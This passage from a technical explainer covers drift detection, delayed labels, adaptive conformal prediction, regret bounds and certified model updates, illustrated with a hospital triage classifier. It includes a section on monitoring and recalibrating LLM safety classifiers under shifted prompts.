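The drawback is that bettors that start late receive very little of the stake, because infinitely many shares can add up to 1 only if they shrink over time. Liu and colleagues make the shares shrink slowly, but the bettor that starts after 10,000 quiet cases still gets less than a millionth of the stake. To bring the total to 20 on its own, it has to multiply its money about 24 million times, which is 17 units of evidence on the logarithmic scale. A bettor that starts with the full stake needs 3.

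The same split would work for bets on labelled errors. With both error rates known, each case adds 0.046 units, so the hospital would need about 370 labelled cases to detect a change after 10,000 quiet ones, and about 430 after 100,000. The delay grows only with the logarithm of the quiet period.

No method can avoid this growth at every possible change time. The cases from 10,000 to 20,000 form 50 windows of 200. If nothing changes, the chances of a false alarm in the separate windows add up to at most 5%, so in at least one window the chance is at most 0.1%. If the data change at the start of that window, catching the change within 200 cases requires enough evidence to make an alarm likely under the new data when it had at most a 0.1% chance under the old data. The cases from one million to two million form 5,000 such windows, and in at least one of them the chance is at most 0.001%, so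 the detector needs more evidence to catch a change there within 200 cases.

Liu and colleagues prove that for some change times between t and 2t, the average delay is at least of the order of ln(t/α)/KL(Q‖P), where α is the permitted chance of ever raising a false alarm. This holds even for a detector that knows both distributions. Because the bound grows with t, a hospital that plans to run its monitor for years may do better to limit the frequency of false alarms instead of the chance of ever having one, especially if an alarm only leads to a review of recent cases.

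### Measured delays

Liu and colleagues tested their method on simulated scores whose mean rose by one standard deviation, and on photographs that changed from clean to badly corrupted. Each monitor had 1,000 reference scores. The table gives the median number of cases between the change and the alarm.

| Data | Quiet cases before the change | Restarting portfolio | Conditional martingale | Standard martingale |
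|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated scores | 0 | 22 | 24 | 31 |
| Simulated scores | 600 | 48 | 73 | 84 |
| Simulated scores | 4,000 | 54 | 216 | 227 |
| Photographs | 0 | 17 | 67 | 75 |
| Photographs | 1,000 | 42 | 84.5 | 78 |
| Photographs | 8,000 | 50.5 | 244.5 | 264 |

After the longest quiet periods, the restarting portfolio detected changes four to five times as fast as the conditional martingale. With no quiet period, most of its lead on the photographs came from a warm-up of about 50 images, during which the other two methods placed no bets. After 125 clean images, the conditional martingale was slightly faster, detecting the change in 28 images compared with 33 for the portfolio. The portfolio's advantage was also smaller when the change was gradual. When the mean of the simulated scores drifted upwards at the slowest rate tested, after 4,000 quiet cases, the portfolio took 88 cases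 to detect the change and the conditional martingale took 179.

These changes were large and affected every case. A rise of one standard deviation moves the average rank from 50% to 76%, whereas the hospital's new group moves it to 58%. The theoretical bound on the delay grows roughly with the inverse square of the edge that remains after tax. If actual delays grow the same way, the hospital's delay would be about 1,500 cases rather than 54.

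At 1,000 patients a day, a monitor that does not wait for labels would raise an alarm after a day and a half, compared with 34 days for the monitor that does. But the earlier alarm would not show whether the classifier was making more errors.

Memory also limits how many cases the algorithm can process at once. Liu and colleagues wrote a fast version that processed 12,000 cases in 43 seconds but used 7.8 GiB of memory. They estimate that a computer with 32 GiB could handle about 20,000 cases in one run, which is less than three weeks of patients.

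### How late labels weaken the evidence for a decision

The 30-day wait for labels delays the alarm. It also means that on any given day the hospitals don't yet know the outcomes of 30,000 of their decisions, and their latest measured error rate describes patients from a month ago.

Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the wait for confirmed outcomes a "blind period" and proposes a score for the evidence that remains. The score combines four quantities between 0 and 1. Completeness is the share of recent decisions with a confirmed outcome. Freshness falls exponentially with the age of the latest labels. Reliability is high if the old evidence still describes how outcomes depend on inputs, and representativeness is high if that evidence covers the current mix of inputs. If completeness or reliability is below a chosen minimum, the whole score shrinks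 in proportion, so high values elsewhere cannot make up for the shortfall.

Solozobov tested the score on about 590,000 card transactions with simulated waits of 30 to 180 days. After 60 days without new labels, the score was 0.418 when nothing had changed and 0.242 when concept drift had occurred. Both are below Solozobov's suggested minimum of 0.5, so the evidence had become too weak even when the model was as accurate as before. An operator would have had difficulty telling the two cases apart. The label-free indicators detected every change that affected the inputs, but they did not detect the loss of reliability when concept drift left the inputs unchanged.

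Confidence-based performance estimation, a common substitute for labels, has the same weakness. This method, from the software project NannyML, calculates a model's expected accuracy from its predicted probabilities. In the example of the virus that causes no fever, if the classifier was correctly calibrated beforehand, its estimated error would stay at 4% after its true error had risen to 20%.

The score helps track ageing evidence, but it has no error probability. Solozobov chose the weights and thresholds, and says that linking a score to an action requires calibration for each deployment. Because of how completeness is defined, the score also falls when only a sample is labelled. The hospitals label 5% of patients, so their completeness cannot exceed 0.05. If the chosen minimum were 0.5, their score would be about 0.08 even with instant labels and the highest value on every other component.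 Yet a random 5% sample is good evidence about the average error, and a few hundred labels from it can support a valid bound.

The first labels to arrive may be less trustworthy than a small random sample. In card fraud, they come from customers who report unauthorised charges, and the rest arrive over weeks or months. Similarly, a hospital that counted outcomes as they arrived could learn first about patients who quickly got worse. Its early error rate would then differ from the rate among all patients, even if nothing had changed.

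### A silent alarm is not a certificate

For the first 30 days after the new group arrives, an error monitor receives no labels from the new regime, so it will almost certainly raise no alarm, whether the new error rate is 5% or 50%. Even after labels arrive, the tests limit false alarms but not missed changes.

Experiments can measure how often a monitor misses a particular change. After 8,000 clean photographs, the restarting portfolio detected 82% of the corruptions within 100 images, and the two older methods detected none that quickly. If no alarm had sounded after 100 images, that would have been some evidence against a severe corruption with the first method, but no evidence with the other two. An operator who wants to treat the lack of an alarm as reassuring has to specify which change the monitor would probably have detected by then.

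Certifying that the error is below 7% requires an upper bound on the error. If clinicians check a random 225 patients from one period and find nine errors, the exact 95% upper bound is just under 7%. The hospitals collect that many labelled cases in only four and a half days, though they would need more if they repeated the calculation every day until it succeeded. Only this test justifies the claim, because the monitor might raise no alarm either before or after it.

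Certifying performance on a small group of cases takes longer. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (Lanotte, 2026) considers rules such as "staff respond to a low-oxygen alert within a set time", which an AI system may propose to revise as conditions change. A revised rule can work well on average while failing every time in the most serious cases, so Lanotte requires separate evidence for those cases. To certify a 90% success rate with a bound that stays valid under repeated checks, the method needs at least 928 serious cases, even if every response succeeds. If serious cases make up 1% of the total, collecting that many takes about 92,800 cases.

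### Why claims about future cases need a stability assumption

Lanotte's procedure picks a candidate rule and then tests it on later cases, so the choice of rule cannot bias the test. A successful certificate bounds the average success probability of the hospital cases used in the test. It does not cover the next case, because two processes can produce the same history, including the test results and the decision to activate the rule, and then continue differently.

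Suppose two hospitals have identical records up to tonight. At one, the patients stay the same and the error remains 4%, while at the other, the new group starts to arrive tomorrow and the error rises to 11.2%. Any calculation on the records gives both hospitals the same certificate, so a certificate that next month's error will be below 7% would be right for one and wrong for the other. More records from before tonight would not help, because they would also be identical.

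To make a claim about future cases, the hospital must assume something that connects them to past ones. Lanotte assumes that the success probability stays constant within a regime, and makes the claim conditional on the regime continuing. A weaker assumption would be that the error rate rises by at most one percentage point a month. A 6% bound on the error rate for patients from a month ago would then support a bound of 7% today and 8% a month from now. When labels arrive after 30 days, the hospital needs such an assumption even for the patients now in its waiting room.

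## Adjusting predictions as the data change

An operator who can't defend an assumption linking future cases to past ones can instead try to control an average over many cases. To do this, the operator keeps the model fixed and adjusts its threshold after every outcome.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, adaptive conformal inference (ACI). Suppose the hospital wants its prediction sets to miss the true urgency level for α = 10% of patients. With 99 calibration scores, it used to take the 90th smallest as a fixed threshold. Under ACI it uses a level αₜ that changes from patient to patient, and the threshold is the calibration score with rank 100 × (1 − αₜ), rounded up. When the hospital learns the patient's true urgency, it sets errₜ to 1 if the set missed it and 0 otherwise, and computes

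αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

The step size γ controls how fast the level moves. With γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.009, which raises the threshold and makes the next set larger. A set that contains the true answer raises the level by 0.001.

| Patient | Level αₜ | Threshold | Set contains the true answer | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 90th smallest | yes | 0.101 |
| 2 | 0.101 | 90th smallest | no | 0.092 |
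| 3 | 0.092 | 91st smallest | no | 0.083 |
| 4 | 0.083 | 92nd smallest | yes | 0.084 |

One miss moves the level as far as nine successes move it back, so the level can settle only if about one set in ten misses.

### Why the average comes out right

If the level falls below 0, the set contains every possible answer and cannot miss, so the level rises again. If it climbs above 1, the set is empty and must miss, so the level falls. A single step is always smaller than γ, so the level never leaves the range from −γ to 1 + γ. After T patients, adding up all the steps gives

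final level = α₁ + γ × (αT − number of misses).

Because the final level is bounded, the number of misses cannot be far from αT. Dividing by γT gives the bound of Gibbs and Candès:

| miss rate − α | ≤ ( max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ ) / (γT).

With a 10% target, a starting level of 0.1 and a step size of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.91/10, or 9.1 percentage points, after 1,000 patients and 0.9 points after 10,000.

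The 9.1 points apply mostly to the harmless side, where the hospital has fewer misses than intended. The level starts at 0.1, so it can fall by at most 0.11, and the hospital can have at most 111 misses in 1,000. The level can rise by as much as 0.91, so there could be as few as 9 misses.

This proof uses no probability, so the bound holds even if the patients depend on each other, drift or come from an adversary. In exchange, the guarantee covers only an average over all test points, instead of giving a probability for each one (*Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability*, 2025). Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, note that without assumptions about the data, guaranteeing coverage at a given moment would require infinitely wide intervals. Any answer that a set leaves out could be the correct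 one for the next case.

*Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) compares algorithms with the best fixed interval chosen in hindsight. If the cases are exchangeable, an algorithm can match that interval's length and still come close to the target average coverage. On arbitrary sequences, any algorithm that keeps its intervals nearly as short must miss the true value more often than the target allows, by a multiplicative factor.

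ACI also needs the outcome of each case before the next prediction, and Gibbs and Candès list delayed outcomes as an open problem. Because results take 30 days, the group of hospitals would issue 30,000 prediction sets after a change before the first new outcome could move the threshold. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) studies a harder case, in which the system receives the true answer only when it requests that answer instead of giving a prediction set.

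### What a correct average can hide

Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues (2023) show in *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* that coverage alone is not a sufficient goal. Their example predictor, applied to the hospital, would give nine patients in ten a set with every urgency level and the tenth an empty set. Coverage would be exactly 90% whatever the patients were like, but the sets would be worthless.

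ACI can end up doing almost the same thing. If a change is so severe that every true answer scores above all 99 of the hospital's calibration scores, any finite threshold misses. After 11 misses the level has fallen from 0.1 to 0.001, and the set contains every answer. Nine such sets raise the level to 0.01, where the threshold is finite again and the next set misses. The cycle then repeats, with nine full sets for every miss. Coverage alone would look normal at 90%, so the hospital should also track the size of its sets.

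Errors can also cluster just after a change. Suppose 500 unusually easy patients arrive first and every set contains the true answer. ACI raises the level to 0.6, which lowers the threshold to the 40th smallest score. If the severe change comes now, the next 66 sets all miss before the level is low enough for a full set. The early excess coverage offsets these misses, so coverage over all 566 patients is 88%, close to the target, even though it is zero over the last 66.

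Milder changes do less damage. Gibbs and Candès analyse a simplified case in which the miss rate changes in proportion to the level. If each one-point change in the level changes the miss rate by one point, and γ is 0.01, the excess miss rate shrinks by 1% with each patient. After a jump in the miss rate from 10% to 18%, the excess would halve about every 69 patients, and there would be eight extra misses in all. A larger step size would speed up the recovery but make the sets swing between too small and too large when the data are stable.

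Gibbs and Candès tested ACI with a step size of 0.005 on forecasts of stock market volatility. During the 2008 financial crisis, coverage for the mortgage company Fannie Mae fell sharply with a fixed level but stayed near 90% with ACI. They also predicted vote totals for about 3,000 US counties in the 2020 election, ordering the counties by time zone to imitate the order of reporting. When the time zone changed, coverage fell with the fixed level but not with ACI. However, the researchers averaged coverage over about two years of trading or 300 counties, and a short run of misses barely changes an average over a window that long.

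Gibbs and Candès also bound how far the miss probability for a single case strays from 10%, assuming that the data switch between hidden states and that ACI is past its start-up phase. In the one-for-one case with γ = 0.01, the bound on the typical (root-mean-square) deviation is 7 percentage points even if the ideal level never moves, and 12 if it moves by 0.0001 per case on average. The true deviations may be much smaller, but a hospital could not use these bounds to certify much about the next patient.

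Like the hospital's original error bound, the average miss rate can hide poor results for one group. The average is 10% if the sets miss 5% of the old patients and 30% of the new group. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth, 2025) extends ACI by giving each group its own contribution to the threshold, and proves a coverage bound for every group. In the paper's experiments, the method reached the target coverage faster than an earlier method for groups. Like separate certificates for each group, these bounds do not cover a group the hospital has not yet seen.

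### Regret

Researchers in online learning, where a learner acts and gets feedback one case at a time, use a similar kind of guarantee. Each case carries a loss. If the threshold is b and the true answer scores S, the usual choice here is the pinball loss, which for a 10% target is

0.9 × (S − b) if the threshold is too low, and 0.1 × (b − S) if it is too high.

When the scores come from one fixed distribution, the threshold with the lowest expected loss is their 90th percentile. ACI's update is a gradient step on a loss of this form.

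Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single threshold chosen in hindsight. A typical theorem limits regret after T cases to a multiple of √T, so the average regret per case goes to zero as T grows, for any sequence of data. Like ACI's bound, this is a limit on the total and gives no guarantee for any particular case.

Requiring low regret rules out the predictor that alternates between full and empty sets, whose regret can grow in proportion to T, but it does not guarantee coverage. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (Liu, Dobriban and Orabona, 2026) discusses an example in which every score equals S and the learner sets its threshold at S + 1/√t for case t. Its regret is at most 0.2√T, yet it covers every case instead of 90% of them. Reversing the sign is more alarming, because a threshold of S − 1/√t misses every case even though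 its regret is at most 1.8√T, or 0.018 per case after 10,000 cases.

Ramalingam and colleagues show when the two guarantees coincide. Low regret implies coverage if the outcomes are independent draws from one distribution and the learner sets the threshold without using the inputs. For arbitrary data, they use swap regret, which compares the learner with the best alternative separately for each threshold value it has used. Under mild conditions, low swap regret is equivalent to correct coverage at each of those values. Mixing full and empty sets fails this test because the full sets cover the outcome 100% of the time instead of at the target rate.

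Liu and colleagues prove that another strengthened form, linearized regret, also implies coverage. Linearized regret replaces each difference in loss with the slope of the loss times the distance between the two thresholds, so a long run of tiny errors in one direction counts heavily. They use this result to build a method with no step size to tune. On real and simulated data, they report a consistently better trade-off between set size and coverage than earlier online methods.

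### Recent intervals and control-style updates

Total regret can be low even if predictions are very poor for a week, so Bhatnagar and colleagues limit the regret over every interval, whatever its length. Their algorithm starts a new copy of a simple learner at each case, runs it for a limited time, and averages the thresholds of the copies still running, giving more weight to those that have performed well. Copies that start after a change are unaffected by data from before it, like the restarted tests used to detect drift.

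For an interval of k cases in a stream of T, with scores between 0 and 1, the theorem bounds the regret by 15√(k(ln T + 1)). In a stream of 10,000 cases, this bound is below the largest possible regret only if the interval is longer than about 2,800 cases. The theorem therefore gives the hospital little protection in the first few hundred cases after a change, and the argument for the method rests on experiments.

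Bhatnagar and colleagues ran one experiment on 4,227 daily time series with a 90% coverage target. For each series, they found the stretch of 20 forecasts whose coverage was furthest from the target. With one of the three forecasting models, this gap averaged 47 points for ordinary conformal intervals, 31 for an earlier method that combines copies of ACI with different step sizes, and 21 for the new algorithm. Part of the remaining gap is chance, since five misses in 20 forecasts already put coverage 15 points below the target. They prove coverage on every time interval only under assumptions about the distribution of the scores, since low regret on an interval is not the same as coverage on it.

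Angelopoulos and colleagues borrow from the controllers that engineers use to hold a temperature or speed steady. Their method has three parts:

- The threshold rises after a miss and falls after a success, as in ACI, but it moves on the scale of the scores themselves. This avoids the infinite sets that ACI can produce after a run of misses.
- A correction based on the running total of excess misses pushes harder as the total grows.
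- A second model, the "scorecaster", predicts the next scores from past data, so the threshold can move before the misses occur.

Long-run coverage holds even if the scorecaster is poor, provided its forecasts stay within the same range as the scores. A good scorecaster improves coverage in the short run. In the winter of 2020–21, the official ensemble of US forecasters kept underpredicting COVID-19 deaths in California four weeks ahead. Its 80% intervals missed in eight weeks out of ten, while the controlled version missed in three because the scorecaster had learned from similar errors in other states. Ten weeks in one state is a small sample, though Angelopoulos and colleagues report similar improvements elsewhere. They also chose some of the controller's constants by rule of thumb.

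### When an average is enough

An average error rate is a reasonable target if errors are frequent, small and reversible. If a nurse looks again at every waiting patient within ten minutes, a prediction set that misses the true urgency level causes a short delay, and the hospital mainly needs to know how often that happens. If a miss sends a patient with sepsis home, correct predictions for later patients do not make up for it.

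ACI is poorly suited to settings where errors are irreversible. Each time a prediction set contains the true outcome, ACI lowers the threshold, which shrinks later sets until one misses.

Most algorithms with regret guarantees have a related problem, according to *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024). These algorithms assume that every mistake is recoverable, and learn by trying more or less everything. Plaut and colleagues instead multiply together the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. Suppose a learner's total risk after T cases is √T. At 10,000 cases, that is 1% per case, which might be fine if each mistake only caused a short delay. But the chance of getting through all 10,000 cases without a catastrophe would be 0.99 to the power of 10,000, which is practically zero. A 99% chance would require a risk of about one in a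 million per case. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) concludes more generally that total regret, not just regret per case, must go to zero as the planned number of cases grows.

Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, a learner either keeps asking a mentor for help or almost certainly causes a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of acting belongs to a class that an ordinary online learner could learn, their algorithm's regret and the share of cases on which it asks both go to zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* describes the basic idea as acting alone in situations close to ones the learner has already asked about and asking in all others. This protection depends on a mentor who answers before the learner acts, whereas ACI receives the outcome afterwards.

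### Recalibrating safety classifiers without labels

Labels are especially scarce for safety classifiers, which screen the prompts that users send to a language model. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests whether such a classifier can detect a change from its own scores and then recalibrate without new labels. Leong leaves testing ACI to future work.

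Leong used four classifiers, with 86 million to 9 billion parameters, and five kinds of changed prompts, including paraphrases and mixed-language text. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 changed ones. A monitor used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to compare the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference set from the start of the stream. It raised an alarm if the statistic exceeded a threshold set on unchanged streams. Leong ran each combination of classifier, prompt change and window size 20 times, for a total of 800 runs.

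A run counted as a detection only if the monitor raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching unchanged stream. This happened in 694 of 800 runs (86.8%). The monitor eventually raised an alarm on every changed stream, so the other 106 runs failed because of false alarms. With the 100-score window, the average delay was 39.7 prompts.

These figures come from an easy setting. The changed prompts were mostly harmful and the earlier ones harmless, so the monitor had to detect a change in the mix of prompts. Leong says the test does not measure how well the monitor detects a loss of accuracy. The monitor raised false alarms on 2% to 9.5% of unchanged streams, depending on the classifier. When Leong gave one classifier more varied harmless traffic, its false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the alarm threshold on similar traffic brought the rate down to 2.6%.

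The recalibration step reweighted old calibration cases to resemble the new prompts, as WATCH does after mild shifts. The target was 90% coverage. For paraphrased prompts it helped only one of the four classifiers:

| Classifier | Coverage before the change | After, uncorrected | After, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% | 37% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 17.5% | 19% |
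| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% |

To find the weights, Leong trained a simple model to tell old prompts from new ones by their embeddings, which contain between 768 and 4,096 numbers each. With only a few hundred prompts, the model separated the two groups perfectly for the three classifiers that failed. It scored every old prompt as completely unlike the new ones, so all the calibration cases received the same minimum weight. The reweighting therefore had almost no effect, and the software raised no error.

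Compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers made the separation imperfect and the weights useful again. On a collection of real hostile prompts, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. The method failed again for both classifiers at 128 numbers, and Leong did not repeat the 32-number test on the other kinds of change.

Even the successful results are hard to interpret. All the calibration prompts were harmless and all the new ones counted as harmful, so the labels had changed along with the inputs. Weights based on inputs are not designed to correct for a change in labels. Leong also did not measure the size of the prediction sets. With only two possible labels, a set that contains both is always right, but the system abstains when it produces one. Coverage of 88.5% could therefore mean that the classifier had recovered, or that it was abstaining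 on most prompts.

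## Updating the model and keeping its guarantee

Recalibration can widen the prediction sets for the hospital's new patients, but it does not change the classifier, which will keep misclassifying 40% of those patients until someone retrains it. After retraining, the hospital can choose between the old classifier and the new one, but it has no valid certificate for either, because the original certificate does not cover the new mix of patients or a retrained model.

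Testing the new version uses up labels that could have improved it. The group of hospitals sees 1,000 patients a day and labels a random 5% of them. Once outcomes from the new regime start to come in, ten days yield 500 labelled cases, about 100 of them from the new patient group. Certifying an error rate below 7% takes 225 cases if the new version gets nine of them wrong. That leaves 275 for training, only about 55 of them from the new group. The hospitals could train on all 500 and test on the next 225 labels to arrive, but the old classifier would then stay in use for another four and a half days and make about 320 more errors than it would have before the regime changed.

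### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

An update can also make the model worse at what it already does well, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on the 17 single-digit sums that include a one, until it answered them all correctly, and then on sums that include a two. After a single round of training on the new sums, the network could no longer answer the old ones properly. It used the same weights for both sets of sums, and nothing in the later training preserved the earlier answers.

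Loss of plasticity is the opposite problem, in which many updates leave a network worse at learning anything new. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues demonstrated it in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) by training a network on thousands of tasks in a row, each of which was to tell two kinds of photograph apart. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a linear model achieves.

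In 2026 forgetting is much easier to control than it was, but plasticity, the ability to keep learning new material, remains a problem. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) taught language models new facts in a sequence of tasks. After five later updates, a model retained 19.3% of what it had learned from the first task. When a sample of the earlier material was mixed into every update, a technique called rehearsal, it retained 84.8%. In two six-task runs with an 8-billion-parameter model, also with rehearsal, every earlier task ended at 92.8% or more of its original level. But the model's recall of each task just after learning it fell from 0.76 for the first task to 0.38 for the last in one run, and from 0.82 to 0.45 in the other. Rehearsal also requires keeping the old training material, which privacy rules may prevent a hospital from doing.

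### A file that stays the same while the model learns

Liu and colleagues argue that the main burden of updating a model in use is losing its certification, not the computing time. A released model has a benchmark report, a safety review, integration tests and sometimes an outside approval, all of which refer to one specific file. Any ordinary update produces a different file, and someone has to redo the work. They give no figures for either burden, but the argument fits the hospital well. Retraining a triage classifier might take an afternoon, whereas the labels to test it take days to collect and a month to arrive.

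Their method makes use of rounding. To save memory, developers often release language models with 4-bit weights, so that each weight takes one of only sixteen values, multiplied by a scale that a block of weights shares. Suppose a stored weight is 0.50 and the neighbouring values are 0.40 and 0.60. Any number between 0.45 and 0.55 rounds to 0.50, and in-cell learning puts new knowledge only into that gap, or cell. During training the weight in use is

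weight = stored value + M × tanh(u),

where M is the distance from the stored value to the nearer edge of the cell, less a small safety margin, and u is what training adjusts. Since tanh always lies strictly between −1 and 1, no amount of training can push the weight out of its cell. Rounding the updated model gives back the published file, bit for bit. The update travels as a separate file, and an operator who regrets it can subtract it.

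On published models, the method stored 83% to 99% of a collection of real facts. The bit-for-bit check held in every run except two long sequences, in which one weight out of 1.4 billion left its cell at the sixth update.

However, users get their answers from the updated model, which behaves differently from the file. After the first task alone, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, was down 8.2 points. Liu and colleagues say that the original validation does not carry over to the updated model. The file remains an exact reference point for tracing and undoing updates. The hospital's certificate would therefore still cover a file it could restore at any moment, but not the classifier sorting its patients.

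The gaps also fill up as tasks are added. In the sequences with a smaller model, each task left 78% to 85% of the room available before it, and the researchers estimate that one file can absorb in total only about 2.3 to 3.4 times what the first task added. To make more room, the operator rounds the updated weights again and publishes the result as a new major version. In five such renewals, average benchmark accuracy fell by 0.8 points. Each renewal changed 1% to 35% of the stored codes, so the operator has to renew any approval tied to the old file.

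The paper's argument is a chain of eight claims, and the last is unresolved because nobody knows whether an operator can keep renewing the file indefinitely. In one sequence of nine renewals, the scales grew by a third and showed no sign of levelling off. Larger scales mean coarser steps between the values the file can store, so the growth may eventually reduce accuracy.

### Keeping the weights inside a safe region

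Three other methods are meant to carry an actual guarantee from one version of a model to the next. They limit different quantities, and their guarantees apply to different cases.

| Method | What it limits | Cases the promise refers to | New labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe region of weights | Error on the original task | The original task's distribution | None once the region has its certificate |
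| Declared scope | Share of decisions that change outside the scope | Traffic outside the scope during the audit | None |
| Labelled disagreements | Rise in error from the old version to the new | All traffic during the audit | Only where the versions disagree |

In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) look for a range for each weight before anyone proposes an update. Any model with all its weights inside these ranges must meet a requirement, such as an error below 7% on the original task. The ranges form a box around the current model. An operator can then train on any data with any algorithm and move each weight outside its range back to the nearest limit.

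Certifying a box requires knowing how every model in it would classify each test case. Suppose a classifier marks a patient as urgent when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive, and the box allows w₁ from 0.9 to 1.1 and w₂ from −0.6 to −0.4. An urgent patient with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1 scores between 1.2 and 1.8, so every model in the box classifies this patient correctly. An urgent patient with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2 scores between −0.3 and 0.3, so some models get this one wrong, and the case counts as an error. In a neural network, the calculation passes such ranges from layer to layer. The share of test cases that count as errors, plus the usual margin for sampling, is an upper limit on the error of every model in the box.

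With 2,000 test cases, the exact bound stays below 7% as long as there are no more than about 120 errors. The hospital's classifier already makes 80, so the box may put only about 40 more cases in doubt. The hospital must also choose the box before drawing these test cases, just as it must fix a classifier before testing it.

A box that contains only the current weights is perfectly safe but allows no learning, so the box needs room in the directions the next update requires. Those directions are hard to choose without knowing what the update will be. In a test with handwritten digits, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained a small network on one task, computed a box, and trained the network on a second task inside that box. Accuracy on the second task was 20%. Using the first task's data to guess which weights to leave free raised it to 39% at best. With a sample of data from the second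 task, it reached 73%. A hospital could supply such a sample before adding a known group of patients, but not before unexpected drift.

The ranges also become looser with every layer, because the calculation assumes the worst case in each one. In a deep network, the early layers may have to stay almost frozen. The experiments reflect this limit. The digit network had only three layers, two of them convolutional. For a larger photograph classifier, the updates after the first task changed only the final layer, and for language models the researchers trained a single linear layer on top of fixed embeddings. In these experiments the method performed comparably to ordinary ways of preventing forgetting. Its guaranteed accuracy was well above trivial levels, though sometimes far below the measured accuracy.

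The guarantee applies to the original task's distribution, whatever data the update used. For the hospital, the retrained classifier would still have an error below 7% on patients like the old ones, but the guarantee would not cover the new group. With that group at 20% of arrivals, the guaranteed ceiling on overall error is 0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 100% = 25.6%. The method therefore protects against forgetting but not against drift. Once the hospital has enough labels from the new group, it can compute a second box for those patients and keep later updates inside both boxes, which leaves less room to adapt to each new regime.

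### Certifying that behaviour changed only where declared

A useful update should change some decisions, so a limit on how many decisions change overall can't certify it. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) instead limits changes outside a declared scope. Before training, the developer states which inputs the update is meant to affect and publishes a hash of that statement, a short fingerprint that would expose any later rewording. After training, the old and new models run on the same traffic, and every input outside the scope on which they decide differently counts as leakage.

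Measuring leakage doesn't require the true outcomes, because it compares two models' decisions. The bound on leakage is anytime-valid, so the operator can stop testing as soon as the bound is low enough. If no decision outside the scope changes, 451 inputs are enough to certify leakage below 2% with 95% confidence. If the true leakage is 1%, it typically takes about 2,300 inputs.

Suppose the hospital's records identify the new group, and the hospital declares that group as the scope of an update. At worst, each changed decision turns a right answer into a wrong one. The classifier's error on the old patients was at most 4.8% by the exact bound, so after an update with leakage below 2% it is at most 6.8%. Each bound has a 5% risk of being wrong, so the hospital can be 90% confident in the sum. The group of hospitals sees 800 old-type patients a day and could collect 451 of them before the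 first evening. The guarantee therefore carries over to the new version without new labels, provided the old patients' outcomes still follow the old pattern, which the comparison can't check.

Ordinary updates fail this test badly. Usama and Qadir fine-tuned two open-weight language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and checked them on multiple-choice questions from eleven domains. Fine-tuning Qwen on medical questions changed 22.1% of its medical answers and 9.9% of its other answers. Accuracy outside medicine rose by 1.1 points, so a standard benchmark would have shown no problem, even though 7.7% of the non-medical answers had switched between right and wrong.

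Another update taught the model to file science and technology news under business, but it also changed 21.8% of decisions outside news classification. Science was always option D and business always option C in the training examples. More than four fifths of the unintended changes switched the answer to C, so the model had partly learned a rule about the option letters. Shuffling the options during training reduced the unintended changes to 7.9% of decisions outside news classification, which was still too high for a 5% certificate.

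Training directly against leakage worked. While training the model on the new task, Usama and Qadir also gave it unlabelled questions in the format it would see in deployment and penalised it for moving away from the old version's answers, which they call anchoring. Leakage fell to 3.3% for the medical update and 1.6% for the news update. The news update kept its full effect, but in a larger comparison the small medical gain on Qwen shrank from 2.8 points to between 1.5 and 2.2.

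Small leaks add up over a series of updates. If the first and last versions disagree on an input outside every declared scope, then at least two consecutive versions must also disagree on it. The total drift outside all the scopes is therefore no more than the sum of the leaks. The researchers applied four updates in a row, for medicine, law, news filing and edited facts.

| Model | Drift after four plain updates | After four anchored updates | Certified limit, summed over anchored updates | Certified limit, first version against last |
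|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.0% | 4.3% | 12.0% | 5.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.1% | 5.8% | 17.6% | 6.8% |

An operator can get a much tighter limit by keeping the original model and comparing it directly with the latest version than by adding up the certificates for each update. If each update can leak up to 5%, the sum reaches 100% after about 20 updates and is no longer useful as a limit. Both limits exclude every input that any of the four scopes covered, so after a long series of broad declarations the certificate would protect few inputs.

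Here too, the average can hide large changes in a small group. An anchored update that edited facts leaked only 5.3% overall on Qwen but rewrote about 90% of the answers about closely related facts. The method also needs a clear decision to compare. On open-ended chat, running the unchanged model with a different batch size altered the substance of 21% of Qwen's responses and 11% of Llama's, which is too much background variation for any update to be certified.

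The guarantee covers out-of-scope traffic as it was at the time of the audit. Usama and Qadir show how to extend it to a later mix of traffic if the operator supplies a bound on the density ratio. When they anchored on one set of subjects and audited on another, seven of eight updates still earned a 5% certificate. They did not test real traffic as it changed over time.

### Labelling only the disagreements

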